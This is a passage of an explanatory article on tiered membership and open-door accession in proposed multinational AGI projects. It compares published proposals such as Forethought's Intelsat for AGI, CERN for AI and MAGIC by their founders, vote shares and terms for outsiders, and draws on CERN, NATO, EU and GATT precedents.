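# Tiered membership and open-door accession in joint AGI projects

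## What a tiered joint AGI project is

A tiered joint AGI project is a programme in which several governments build artificial general intelligence together and sort the participating states into classes, each with its own rights and duties. The founding members form the core, build the system and hold most of the votes. Other states take part on lesser terms, and some may move closer to the core over time. This is a compromise between a closed club of allies and a body open to every state. All three designs are still proposals, so the case for each rests on argument and on older institutions that faced similar choices. In June 2025, Bostrom (2025) wrote in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that he knew of no international organisation that ran a project at the leading edge of AI, and of no national government that publicly did so.

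### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, and governments writing a treaty would have to settle on one. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a draft treaty attached, defines it as AI that can do practically all the economically useful work people do, at a lower cost than people of any skill level. Industry leaders use the term more loosely. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. Neither gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out. Even with a test, the answer can depend on the set-up. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must work out the goals of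 unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning state between requests. Important treaty terms could depend on when AGI is judged to have arrived. Under Forethought's draft, the founders' interim arrangements must give way to definitive ones within five years of AGI's arrival, or by 2045 if that is sooner, and an expert committee rules on the date of arrival if necessary.

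A joint AGI project is one that several governments sponsor and meaningfully oversee. A statement of common aims is not enough. In October 2026, for example, the United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative to harness "Super Intelligence" for science. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) lists its aims as faster discovery, wider access to computing and new ways to fund research. They do not include a system that the signatories would build and govern together.

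The members of a real project would mostly be guarding a file that contains an AI model's weights. An AI model is a program that usually learns from data, and its weights are the numbers that hold what it has learned and, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains, define its behaviour. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates the model from the AI system around it, which adds parts such as a user interface and content filters, so a thief who copies the weights can leave the filters behind. A state can also use a model without holding its weights, by sending requests over a network to computers that somebody else controls. The owner can cut off that access at any time, but nobody can recall a copied file.

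Training compute is the amount of calculation used to produce a model's weights. Engineers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times more, and thinks another increase of that size is possible by 2030. The data centre for it would draw about 5 gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Projects that large are hard to hide and depend on scarce chips, so governments can require developers to get permission for training above a set number of FLOP. Such thresholds go out of date quickly. When Belfield wrote in 2024, 10²⁶ FLOP had become the usual threshold for extra scrutiny. The largest training runs probably passed it in 2025, according to a law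 blog's summary of the evidence, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Forethought's draft treaty sets the threshold at 10²⁷ FLOP and lets the project change it.

Accession, a term from treaty law, is the act by which a state joins a treaty that others have already negotiated and signed. It has the same legal effect as ratification, and a treaty may offer it to all states or only to some, according to InforMEA, a United Nations treaty portal. The *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, states that if a treaty makes no provision for accession, a newcomer can accede only when all the existing parties agree. So when the founders write the treaty, they decide much about how later states can join, perhaps without meaning to.

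CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has both observers and associates. JINR's *Observer Status* (2014), a notice from a Russian-based research institute that had just become an observer, says that observers may attend open sessions of CERN's Council and receive Council documents but take no part in decisions. Associates pay a reduced contribution, get correspondingly reduced benefits and may attend all but the closed sessions, also without a vote. An open door is a standing rule that lets any state meeting published conditions apply to join, but does not guarantee admission. According to NATO's *Enlargement and Article 10* (2024), the military alliance considers any European state that can further its treaty's principles and contribute to the North Atlantic area's security, but every ally must agree before it invites one.

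### The closed core and the universal body

People who favour a closed core worry first about theft. Each extra government adds staff and buildings through which the weights could leak. Belfield, who wants the United States to build with its allies and with leading companies, calls a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, in part because of espionage. Klaus Fuchs, who passed secrets of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime atomic bomb programme, to the Soviet Union, often comes up in this debate. Fuchs was a British citizen, so his case also shows the risk of sharing secrets with allies. Belfield proposes putting the computers on American soil and having American agencies guard them.

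The other attraction of a small club is speed, because a few governments used to sharing secrets can agree faster than 190 that are not. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes the same case for few parties, and its draft treaty starts with only the United States and China on the Executive Council, though the treaty is meant to halt the race rather than run a joint project. Allies also control much of what a project needs, including Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories, and British and Canadian researchers. By pooling these, the club could gain a clear lead, and Belfield expects developers with a clear lead to take their time over security and testing.

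That last step is doubtful, which is the best argument for a universal body. A leader can relax only if nobody is chasing hard, and a state excluded from the project has good reason to chase. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a United Nations project, but concedes that the UN version would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, whose absence could lead to racing or conflict. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) adds that a single global project would let its members shift effort towards safety research and make development more democratic. The dangers also extend beyond member states, an objection that Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* raises to a plan by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, for democracies to share chips with trusted partners and restrict their adversaries' access.

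The objections to a universal body are mostly practical. Bostrom asks how a project with staff from nearly 200 countries could keep its secrets, and Forethought fears stalemate in the Security Council. Even if every state is invited, many may not take part. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most significant work on AI governance. Bostrom's more damaging objection is that a global project would not by itself stop countries from racing. Powerful countries would still have reasons to run national programmes unless every capable state also signed a binding agreement not to. If Bostrom is right, the benefit comes from the limits that states accept, and offering membership is only one way to persuade states to accept them.

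A tiered project aims to get many states to limit their own AI development while sharing its secrets with only a few. The core members keep the weights, the development work and most of the votes. Outer members accept restrictions on what they build in return for something else of value, such as use of the finished system, a share of the profits or a path to a higher tier. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) makes a related suggestion about votes, that giving countries other than the United States real influence over a small number of decisions would secure most of the benefits of an international project. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had already suggested that joint development or shared access might induce states to accept international rules, but it called the idea speculative and left open how to win participation.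 A tiered project can also give enough outsiders access for secrets to leak and still offer states too little to stop a race.

### Concentric, staged and open-door

People discussing "tiers" can easily confuse three ideas. A design is concentric if rights and duties decrease with distance from the core. It is staged if a state can move from one layer to the next by meeting conditions in sequence. It is open-door if a standing rule lets any state of a specified kind start that process.

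The F-35 fighter programme has three concentric tiers. Belfield describes them as reflecting how much money a partner puts in, how much technology it receives and how early it gets the aircraft. Tiers like these can exist without a way for partners to move up. NATO is closer to having an open door without tiers. It takes European applicants through a series of steps, and every country that joins has all the rights and obligations of membership.

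CERN combined all three ideas in 2010. Its Council made every state eligible for membership regardless of location, created the rank of associate, and required states to hold that rank before full membership. Some associates become full members, normally after two to five years, while others remain associates indefinitely. Open eligibility determined which states could apply, but had little to do with when they became members. Five states had already applied when the Council made its decision. Israel became a member in 2014, Serbia in 2019 and Slovenia in 2025. CERN's *Our Member States* still lists Cyprus and Türkiye as associates.

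An invented project shows how the parts fit. Suppose eight governments found it and offer four ranks:

| Tier | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Builds the system, guards the weights, holds 70% of the votes | Pays most of the cost; trains no large model outside the project; admits inspectors |
| Later member | Shares the other 30% of the votes; bids for contracts; hosts a guarded copy of the finished model | Pays a full subscription; accepts the core's training ban and inspections |
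| Associate | Speaks in open meetings without a vote; sends staff to safety testing; buys remote access at cost | Pays a reduced subscription; meets security standards; reports its large data centres; keeps the compute threshold |
| Observer in good standing | Attends open meetings; receives safety findings; buys remote access to approved models | Trains nothing above the compute threshold without permission; allows checks |

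A state is in good standing if it has kept the agreed limits and verification, by inspection or technical means, confirms this. The table shows the concentric part of the design. To illustrate the staged part, suppose that an observer may apply to become an associate after two years in good standing, that an associate may apply for membership after three more, and that two-thirds of the core must approve. To illustrate the open door, suppose that any state may apply to be an observer. The founders could change one of these parts without changing the others. If states had no right to apply for a higher rank, the four ranks would remain, but each state would stay in the one it had. If only democracies could become observers, states already in the project could still advance, but China could not join.

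### Three kinds of outsider

Outsiders differ most in their outside option, meaning what they can achieve if they stay out. Very roughly, a state accepts an offer when

p × B − C > O

where B is the value of the promised benefits, p the chance that the core delivers them, C the cost of dues, inspections and secrecy rules, and O the outside option.

O is large for a rival with its own frontier programme, meaning one that builds some of the most capable models of the day. China is the obvious case. Bostrom thinks such a state may keep its programme even if it owned a significant stake in an American project and trusted the US to respect that stake, because it would still depend on a foreign supplier for something close to military power. Remote access doesn't address that worry, since the supplier can switch it off. Limits that also bind the core, and checks the rival can carry out itself,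 might do more. Bostrom does allow that great powers might step back if racing became, beyond any real doubt, an extreme danger to everyone; O would then be very small.

A middle power with chips or talent has a weaker alternative to joining, but it has something to withhold. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan carry out stages of the chip supply chain that the United States cannot easily replace. Belfield thinks that American allies, if shut out, could pool such assets in their own project, though only as a distant second best, because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence against China. These states would probably want votes and contracts that nobody can later take away. They have in mind the Manhattan Project, to which Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists. The United States kept both countries out of its decisions and, after the war, denied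 them the bomb. Belfield still expects the United States to make the decisions in an AI project and only notify or consult its partners. It is unclear whether an ally with real leverage would accept that.

Most states only use AI. Such a state gives up almost nothing by promising never to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP, because it could not train one anyway. It wants cheap and dependable access, some share of the gains, and an assurance that no member will turn the system against it. It still has some bargaining power. Belfield warns of "compute havens", countries that host data centres beyond the reach of the rules, and a state with spare land and electricity might become one.

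One package is unlikely to suit all three. Cheap remote access in exchange for a training ban would please the state that only uses AI, but it would offer the middle power less than its chips are worth and would not persuade the rival. The founders could add a copy of the weights or a veto to win over the rival, but that would sacrifice the security that justified a small core. Separate offers avoid this problem, but they give the least to the states with the least leverage, and those states will notice.

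### Persuaded or excluded

An outsider counts as persuaded if the offer leads it to join the project or to accept limits that require it to give something up. It counts as excluded if it cannot meet the conditions, or if it meets them and the core does not keep its promise. If a state could meet the conditions but declines, the offer was too small, and the state counts as neither persuaded nor excluded.

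It is hard to establish that a state acted because of the offer. Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The alliance had reaffirmed its openness to other European countries as early as 1994, so the new element in 2022 was the threat. A signature alone is therefore weak evidence that the offer persuaded a state, and it is weaker still if the state could never have built what it promises to forgo. A state's classification can also change. A government that closes its own programme in return for a later seat counts as persuaded when it signs, but it becomes excluded if the seat never comes, and by then it may have no programme to return to.

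## What published proposals offer members, partners and outsiders

Since 2023, researchers have published several plans for building advanced AI jointly. They wrote most of these plans to win over the founders, so they tend to give few details about the terms for everyone else. One plan, however, gives exact vote shares, so readers can work out who could outvote whom.

### Who founds the project

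The most detailed plan is William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", which Forethought published in January 2026. It is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. MacAskill names nine founding countries: the five members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four suppliers of essential chipmaking inputs (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). He admits that this group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to the United States deciding everything alone.

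MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding members to make it easier for China to join later, although on chips alone Taiwan has a better claim than Germany. He also leaves out China, because he presumes that the United States would refuse to include it. Belfield would not invite China to his American-led partnership, so he has no such reason to exclude Taiwan. He lists it among the likely investors, along with the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and European allies such as the Netherlands or France.

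Two plans do not include the United States. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European institution for trustworthy general-purpose AI that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. The founding members would be the EU and its close economic partners, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is aimed at "bridge powers", which it defines as countries with considerable AI talent, data and computers but too little of each to keep up alone, though it does not list them.

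Such a group might not be able to compete. By the memo's count, in October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had AI computers equivalent to 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000. The memo argues that spending money well can make up for some of the gap, and that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the bridge powers' strength, since it includes researchers who grew up in France but now work in California. A weak rival project may still be useful as a threat. MacAskill suggests that allies could threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker, to get better terms from the United States.

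The other plans are vaguer about founders. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, sketches a "CERN for AI" run by a small but growing coalition of companies and countries, but leaves open which ones. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, suggest that powerful states such as the United States and China could lead an initial coalition. In Bostrom's model, a company, probably American, would sell shares to the whole world under its home government's rules, so it needs no founding states. This is not strictly a joint AGI project, but its share classes work much like tiers.

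| Proposal | Founders | Who may join later | What outsiders get | What outsiders give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Five Eyes, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany | Any country, including China; companies worth over $1 trillion, without votes | In good standing: a profit share, remote access, AI trade, promises about sovereignty | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission; attacks on members |
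| CERN for AI (Petropoulos and colleagues) | EU and associated states, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | States that meet the criteria and win a vote, as full or partial members | Places for universities and firms in some programmes | Nothing specified |
| Bridge-power partnership (Abecassis and colleagues) | Unnamed bridge powers | "Research partners"; no procedure | Nothing promised | Nothing specified |
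| Allied partnership (Belfield) | The United States and allies | No procedure; adversaries not invited | The right to buy top AI chips, if they comply with safeguards | Frontier training without oversight |
| CERN for AI (Brundage) | Willing companies and countries | A "steadily growing" coalition; no procedure | Remote access and weaker models, worldwide | Nothing specified |
| Open global investment (Bostrom) | A company and its home government | Anyone who can buy shares | Products, if the home government allows their sale | Nothing for ordinary shares; a pledge on responsible AI for stronger ones |
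| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Possibly the United States and China, with others | Every state; no procedure | Nothing promised | Access to AI chips |

### The terms of Intelsat for AGI

A member state in Forethought's draft treaty contributes money, services or products. In return it gets profits in proportion to its investment, a say in decisions and the right to buy the most advanced chips. It may train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP only if the project approves and can check that the model will not be able to automate much of AI research. The draft invites every country to join on these terms and names China, the EU and "Chinese Taipei", the name Taiwan uses in the World Trade Organization. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a second version of the text, adds that Taiwan might get its stake at a discount in exchange for chip factories. Taiwan could then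 own a larger share of the project than New Zealand, which is a founder, without becoming a founder itself.

Companies worth more than $1 trillion may also join and share the profits, but they have no votes. MacAskill includes them to raise more capital and make the plan easier for industry to accept.

Under the draft, a state that does not want to join can still be in good standing if it has not attacked members, including by hacking, and has verifiably not tried to train a model above the threshold without permission. It then receives a share of the profits and may buy remote access to approved models and trade in products that AI has helped to develop. Members also promise to give it a fair share of newly valuable resources and not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. But the draft lists the right to buy advanced chips only among the benefits of membership, so a state in good standing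 that wants its own first-rate data centre would apparently have to join.

How much is the profit share worth? States in good standing hold 10% of the project between them. Half of that goes to each country equally and half by population. Suppose that 150 states qualify and that one of them has 130 million people, 2% of the combined population. Its stake is

5% ÷ 150 + 5% × 0.02 ≈ 0.13%

If the project paid out $100 billion in a year, the state would receive about $133 million, or roughly a dollar per inhabitant. Most governments would consider that minor unless AGI earned trillions, which it might. Reliable access and the promises about sovereignty probably matter more to them.

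States not in good standing lose all of this, and members stop AI-related trade with them. The draft does not define "AI-related". If AI ends up designing most goods and writing most software, the phrase could cover a large part of world trade, and the ban would be close to an embargo. In the earlier inequality, the profit share raises B, the benefits of accepting, while the trade ban lowers O, the value of staying out. A state that signs mainly to escape the ban is giving in to a threat and may keep the agreement only as long as the threat is credible.

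MacAskill's offer is awkward for China. He encourages it to join, but he also suggests that chip suppliers might promise not to sell to China or Russia if they are not in good standing. To be in good standing, China would have to give up independent training at the frontier. In return, it could buy at most 23% of the project, and only if nobody else bought anything.

### Counting the votes

In Forethought's plan votes follow equity, meaning shares in the ownership of the project. The United States gets 52% and the other eight founders get 15% between them. States in good standing get 10%, and later entrants can buy the remaining 23% in stages. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can take them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds. They include choosing the company that builds the AI, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty. If every share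 carries a vote, the totals are

founders: 52 + 15 = 67

everyone else: 10 + 23 = 33

The founders have enough votes to meet the two-thirds threshold (66.7%) without any later entrant. Blocking them would take slightly more than 33.3% of the vote, and everyone else combined falls about a third of a percentage point short.

The founders' margin is so thin that they can carry a major decision alone only if they agree. The eight smaller founders hold an average of 1.9% each. If one of average size dissents, the founders' total drops to 65.1% and they need another 1.5 points, so a later member with 2% could decide the vote. The United States could also carry a major decision without the other founders if states bought all of the 23% and voted with it, since together they would hold 75%.

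MacAskill's main text prevents this by also requiring at least two-thirds of the founding countries, six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. Any four could therefore block one, for instance the four chip-supply countries or the four Five Eyes partners of the United States. The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes. The omission may be a slip, and MacAskill expects the note to be wrong in its specifics. The omission matters a good deal, though, because some shares carry no votes.

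Companies' shares carry no votes, and MacAskill does not specify whether they still count towards the total. If they don't, and companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, which is just over two-thirds. It would also hold that share on the first day, before any of the 23% had been sold, if unsold shares did not count. States in good standing may not vote either, since the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. Leaving out their 10% as well would give the United States 52 of 67 votes, or 78%. With two-thirds of the vote, it could take every major decision alone under the draft treaty, but under the main text it would still need five other founders. The other eight founders should therefore care far more about the founders' rule than about their 15%.

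On any of these counts, the United States can veto major decisions, including decisions to enforce the project's agreements. The other members therefore could not enforce the treaty by vote against the country most able to break it. This helps explain why MacAskill also proposes putting kill switches in the data centres and dividing the encrypted weights among the founders.

The rule on admission is more generous than the other rules. Refusing a state that is willing to invest and obey the rules counts as a major decision, so it requires two-thirds of the votes, whereas a single NATO ally can block an applicant. If every share votes, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points of the vote to turn China away, which is nearly all the votes the other founders hold. Under the founders' rule, any four founders could insist that China be allowed to invest like anyone else.

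An applicant could still be kept out without anyone refusing it. It joins by buying equity, which the project sells in stages, and the timing of those sales is not on the list of major decisions. On the face of it, the United States could delay the next sale by a simple majority, leaving the applicant with nothing to buy. A small stake would also have limited value, since only countries with more than 1% of the investment sit on the board. The 23% has room for about two dozen such countries at most.

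The rule on good standing has a similar gap. Deciding whether a state is in good standing takes a two-thirds vote, but MacAskill does not say whether members vote to grant that status or to remove it. The United States could withhold good standing alone, but would need other members' support to remove it, at least when all members vote their shares. This difference matters to a government deciding whether to close its AI programme.

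MacAskill defends the 52% by arguing that the United States already dominates AI and would probably accept no less. He has since become more hesitant about having such a project at all, partly because he now thinks that AI progress may speed up less dramatically and that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Forethought does not plan to develop the proposal further, so these gaps may remain unless someone else takes it up.

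### Ways in

Petropoulos and colleagues propose the closest thing to an ordinary admission procedure. Full members vote and can use the models that need the tightest security. Partial members are limited to less sensitive work, such as basic research and products that run in the cloud. Both pay, but full members pay substantially more. Both must also meet criteria fixed in advance, which might cover democracy, human rights and the rule of law, with a stricter standard for full members. Each applicant deals mainly with one existing member, its "champion", and the members then vote on the application. The idea of a champion comes from the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, a trade pact that includes Singapore. A champion spares the applicant from negotiating with every member at once, but could presumably also use the position to extract favours.

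The think tank leaves the size of the majority for later negotiation, but suggests that changes to the expansion policy should need a supermajority both among all full members and among the founders. If every country it has in mind joined, there would be 33 founders. With a two-thirds threshold, 12 of them could block a change, however many states had joined since. This protects the original mission, as the think tank intends, but later members can never make joining easier by themselves.

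The design has no step from partial to full membership. A partial member could presumably apply again, but years of good conduct would not automatically earn it full membership. The rules for losing status are clearer. A member that misbehaves, for example by passing technology to others without permission, could lose its votes for a time, then its access to sensitive technology, and finally its membership. Petropoulos and colleagues hope that British, Swiss and Canadian membership will show that the admission criteria work. That seems optimistic, because founders negotiate their own terms, and admitting three trusted partners at the start would reveal little about how the members would treat a doubtful applicant ten years later.

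Bostrom's route is simpler, since an investor needs only money. Even a rival government could buy shares, up to a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country, though its voting power might be restricted. Bostrom imagines three classes of shares, with one, ten and a thousand votes per share, all with a claim on profits. Anyone could own the one-vote shares. The other two classes might be only for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and the thousand-vote shares could go to key parties at the founding.

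Suppose a company issues 100 shares, of which 90 carry one vote, nine carry ten and one carries a thousand, making 1,180 votes in total. A rival government with 20 ordinary shares gets a fifth of the profits but 1.7% of the votes. If it accepts the framework and holds five ten-vote shares in place of five ordinary ones, it has 5.5% of the votes. Whoever owns the thousand-vote share has 85%. Bostrom's figures are only illustrative, but under this kind of structure ownership can be spread much more widely than control. He argues that the arrangement is still fairer than an American national project, which would leave out the 95.8% of humanity who live elsewhere. He also accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, since they could afford few shares.

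Belfield's proposal would let outside states qualify to buy advanced chips, though he describes no way for them to join the project. Alongside the allied partnership, he proposes two institutions modelled on nuclear agreements. An International AI Agency, like the IAEA, would set and monitor safeguards. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the countries that make advanced AI chips would commit to sell them in quantity only to states that follow the safeguards. A state that falls short can correct the problem and ask to be reassessed. Because chips go out of date within a few years, a state cannot simply stockpile them and then leave.

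The chips agreement gives outsiders a condition they can meet and a reward for meeting it. Belfield thinks that taking part in the agreement might also be a condition for joining the allied project, but it would not guarantee entry. The investors would choose their partners, and a fully compliant country such as Brazil could remain a customer indefinitely. He expects some resentment over which countries may have the chips, particularly from big importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Adversaries would stay outside however well they behaved, but they could receive some evidence about training runs, and perhaps carry out inspections, to reassure them that the project was not preparing a surprise.

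The remaining plans mention a route to membership but don't describe it. Abecassis and colleagues write that participation could range "from founding members to research partners", without explaining how a partner might become a member. They want to leave such choices to the founders, which is reasonable in a short memo. But they also warn that latecomers risk lasting weakness as the costs of entry rise, and the companion article *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* warns that countries that wait may remain outside permanently. If these warnings are right, the founders should make the entry rule one of their first decisions.

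Brundage's coalition is supposed to grow steadily, and he gives countries reasons to join early, such as shaping the project and pleasing those already in it. He offers no criteria or voting rule. He warns that a country or company with a secret AI project could, if it joined, use its votes to slow the joint one while it caught up. One of his suggestions is to let randomly chosen people with no stake in any rival project make some of the decisions. Hausenloy and colleagues go further in principle and want the founders of MAGIC to commit early and credibly to letting every nation take part, but they do not describe what would make the commitment credible.

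*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty for a halt rather than a joint project. Its Executive Council can expand beyond the United States and China, most likely to states with significant power or specific leverage over AI. Many of these bodies would probably choose new members this way. But this approach gives states a reason to build up leverage before applying, for example by acquiring chips, which a treaty on restraint should discourage.

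### What outsiders would give up

MAGIC is the most demanding proposal. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to build advanced AI, in one highly secure facility, and its members would ban all other training above a set amount of computation. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which was already low in 2023. It is about a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4 and a thousandth of the limit in Intelsat for AGI. Unlike that higher limit, it would probably rule out national models that a middle power could afford.

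MAGIC is "exclusive" in that only it may build advanced AI, but membership is open to all states. Those that stay out, or sign and then cheat, lose access to AI chips, their designs and the equipment for making them. Hausenloy and colleagues want many countries to join the ban but only a small group to do the most advanced research. Individual scientists would be chosen based on expertise, security checks, conflicts of interest and some regard for international balance. A country could therefore sign, close its AI programme and have none of its scientists inside the facility, relying on the promise that all members share in the scientific discoveries and economic gains. The proposal sets aside whether a ban is politically feasible, which is the main question for a state with a frontier programme.

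Under the two plans without the United States, outsiders give up nothing, and partial members and research partners don't have to limit their own training. The purpose of these plans is to catch up and depend less on American and Chinese companies. A state's tier depends on how far the core trusts it with technology. The tiers might win Europe more partners, but they would do little to slow a race.

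Brundage wants to slow the race, but he would share the results with everybody through remote access and "distilled" models, which are smaller models that imitate a larger one. He argues on moral grounds that everyone deserves some compensation because everyone bears the risks of superhuman AI. That argument is hard to dispute, but a benefit that a state will get anyway gives it no reason to restrain itself. Forethought also wants to treat outsiders fairly, so it faces a milder version of this problem, which it solves by offering benefits on a few conditions that most states already meet.

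Alternatively, every state could accept limits on AI development before anyone founds a joint project. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers a single global project as one possible condition for ending a treaty that restricts AI development, and assumes that the original limits would still bind everyone outside the project. Rival powers would then enter negotiations with their programmes already on hold, and would have less to lose by merging them. Reaching that point would take perhaps unprecedented coordination, and the paper notes that a successful project could become very powerful relative to any single signatory. Governments that had complied with the treaty for years would have to decide whether to trust the project.

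## Letting members take on different duties

Members of a joint AGI project need not all have the same duties. One state could pay a large subscription and accept strict security rules while another pays little and takes on fewer commitments. Political scientists call this differentiated integration. They developed the term for the European Union, whose members have argued since the 1970s about whether all of them must follow all of its rules. The general idea is also called "variable geometry", although some writers use that term only for arrangements with permanent differences.

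### Time, space and subject

In 1996 Alexander Stubb counted about 30 forms of differentiated integration and sorted them by whether members' duties differ by time, space or subject matter.

In a multi-speed Europe, members take on the same duties at different times. Missiroli, an analyst of EU politics, describes willing and able states going ahead towards shared aims on the assumption that the others will follow. The euro was mostly built this way. Eleven of the 15 EU members adopted it in 1999, and countries that have joined the EU since then must adopt it once they meet tests on matters such as inflation and budget deficits. The others do not always follow, though. Sweden has the same obligation but has put off adopting the euro since its voters rejected it in 2003.

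Differentiation by space puts states in fixed circles. University of Oslo's *What is differentiated integration and what is differentiation?* describes these circles as permanent differences in status, whereas in a multi-speed system all states eventually reach the same level of integration. The EU may soon add a new outer circle. In October 2026, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the EU was discussing Canada as its first "associate member", with possible cooperation on AI, climate, energy and security. She called this an "association without accession", according to The Brussels Times' *EU considers Canada as first ‘associate member,’ von der Leyen confirms* (2026). Canada seems content with that, as Cyprus Mail's *Carney revives prospect of ‘associate EU membership’ in Christodoulides meeting* (2026) reports that its government named associate membership as a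 goal two weeks later.

Under the last arrangement, often called "à la carte", each state chooses which policy areas to take part in. Denmark has an opt-out from the euro, and the Centre for European Reform notes that Ireland, and Britain while it was an EU member, were exempt from the common rules on border controls, asylum and immigration. Most World Trade Organization (WTO) treaties bind every member, but a few are optional. The Agreement on Government Procurement, for example, binds only the members that sign it, and they open their public contracts to one another. WTO members can add a new optional agreement only by consensus, so a member can block one it doesn't intend to sign.

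Real arrangements move between these categories. In 1985, five of the ten members of the European Community, the EU's forerunner, signed the Schengen agreement on removing border checks, outside the Community's treaties. By 2015 it covered 26 countries (Jacques Delors Institute, 2015). Nobody could have known in 1985 whether the other members would join later or Schengen would remain a separate group.

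States inside an organisation also worry about becoming second-class members. In the 1990s, EU governments negotiated general rules for letting some members go ahead of the rest. Several feared the creation of a first class that they might be unable to join. No government was willing to put its name to the first proposal, which an official wrote and the conference secretariat tabled, according to the Robert Schuman Foundation's *The acceleration of differentiated integration and enhanced cooperation*. Those governments were already full members with vetoes, so applicants to an AGI project would have more reason to worry and less power to act.

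### CERN's classes

CERN has 25 member states, which pay in proportion to national income and have full voting rights in its Council, and 11 associates, which have no vote. For some associates, this status is a two-to-five-year stage before membership. For the others, it is a fixed tier.

Japan, the United States, the EU and UNESCO are observers at CERN. CERN has usually given this status to states that made significant contributions to its infrastructure, so a country can help pay for the main collider without having a vote on how CERN runs it. The CERN Council can also take the status away, as it did when it suspended Russia in March 2022. More than 40 other countries, including China and Iran, have only cooperation agreements, but their scientists can still work on experiments.

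A state's class when it joins CERN does not determine its later class. An older version of CERN's list placed Cyprus, Estonia and Slovenia in the stage before membership, and Estonia and Slovenia have since become members. In July 2026, Cyprus's parliament voted 48–0 for agreements that make the country an ordinary associate and leave full membership aside for now (Νεοφύτου, 2026, *Η Βουλή κύρωσε συμφωνίες για νέο καθεστώς της Κύπρου ως Συνδεδεμένου Μέλους*, Cyprus News Agency). Lithuania, an ordinary associate, now wants to become a member, and the CERN Council's president visited Vilnius in October to discuss it (Lrytas, 2026, *Lietuvoje lankosi CERN tarybos pirmininkas*).

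CERN can require little of its associate members because it does no military work and publishes its results, so they have almost nothing to leak.

### Why breadth may cost depth

The usual argument for starting with few members is that the least willing member otherwise sets the terms. Suppose four states are negotiating a common rule by consensus. On a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher number means a deeper commitment, they want 9, 7, 4 and 1, and each vetoes anything deeper than it wants.

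If all four negotiate together, they settle at 1. If the two keenest states start alone, they settle at 7. The others may apply later, but they must accept the 7. Once inside, either could veto a move to 8, but neither could lower the rule, because the founders would veto that. Consensus makes the rule shallow when everyone starts together, but it also protects a deeper rule set by a small group. The weakness of starting small is that the others may not join. The state that wants 4 will join only if it prefers membership at 7 to staying out, and the state that wants 1 may never come.

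The sequential argument comes from *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998), which argued that organisations that start small tend to become deeper than those that start with many members. The paper assumed voting by two-thirds majority instead of consensus, but the reasoning is similar. Reluctant states are kept out at first, then admitted as they become more willing.

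World trade offers some support. In *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, Bearce and Eldredge used data on trade between pairs of countries to test whether the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the WTO, became less effective at promoting trade as they admitted more members. They argue that both did, but accept that the trade-off may appear only as an organisation grows, not when states first form it.

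GATT's founders were willing to start with a broad membership. The treaty began in 1947 with 23 members, about 60% of the world's market economies, and in 1948 it admitted newly independent India, one of the most protectionist countries in the world. Gilligan (2004) gives this example in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, which contains the main reply to Downs, Rocke and Barsoom.

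### Gilligan's reply

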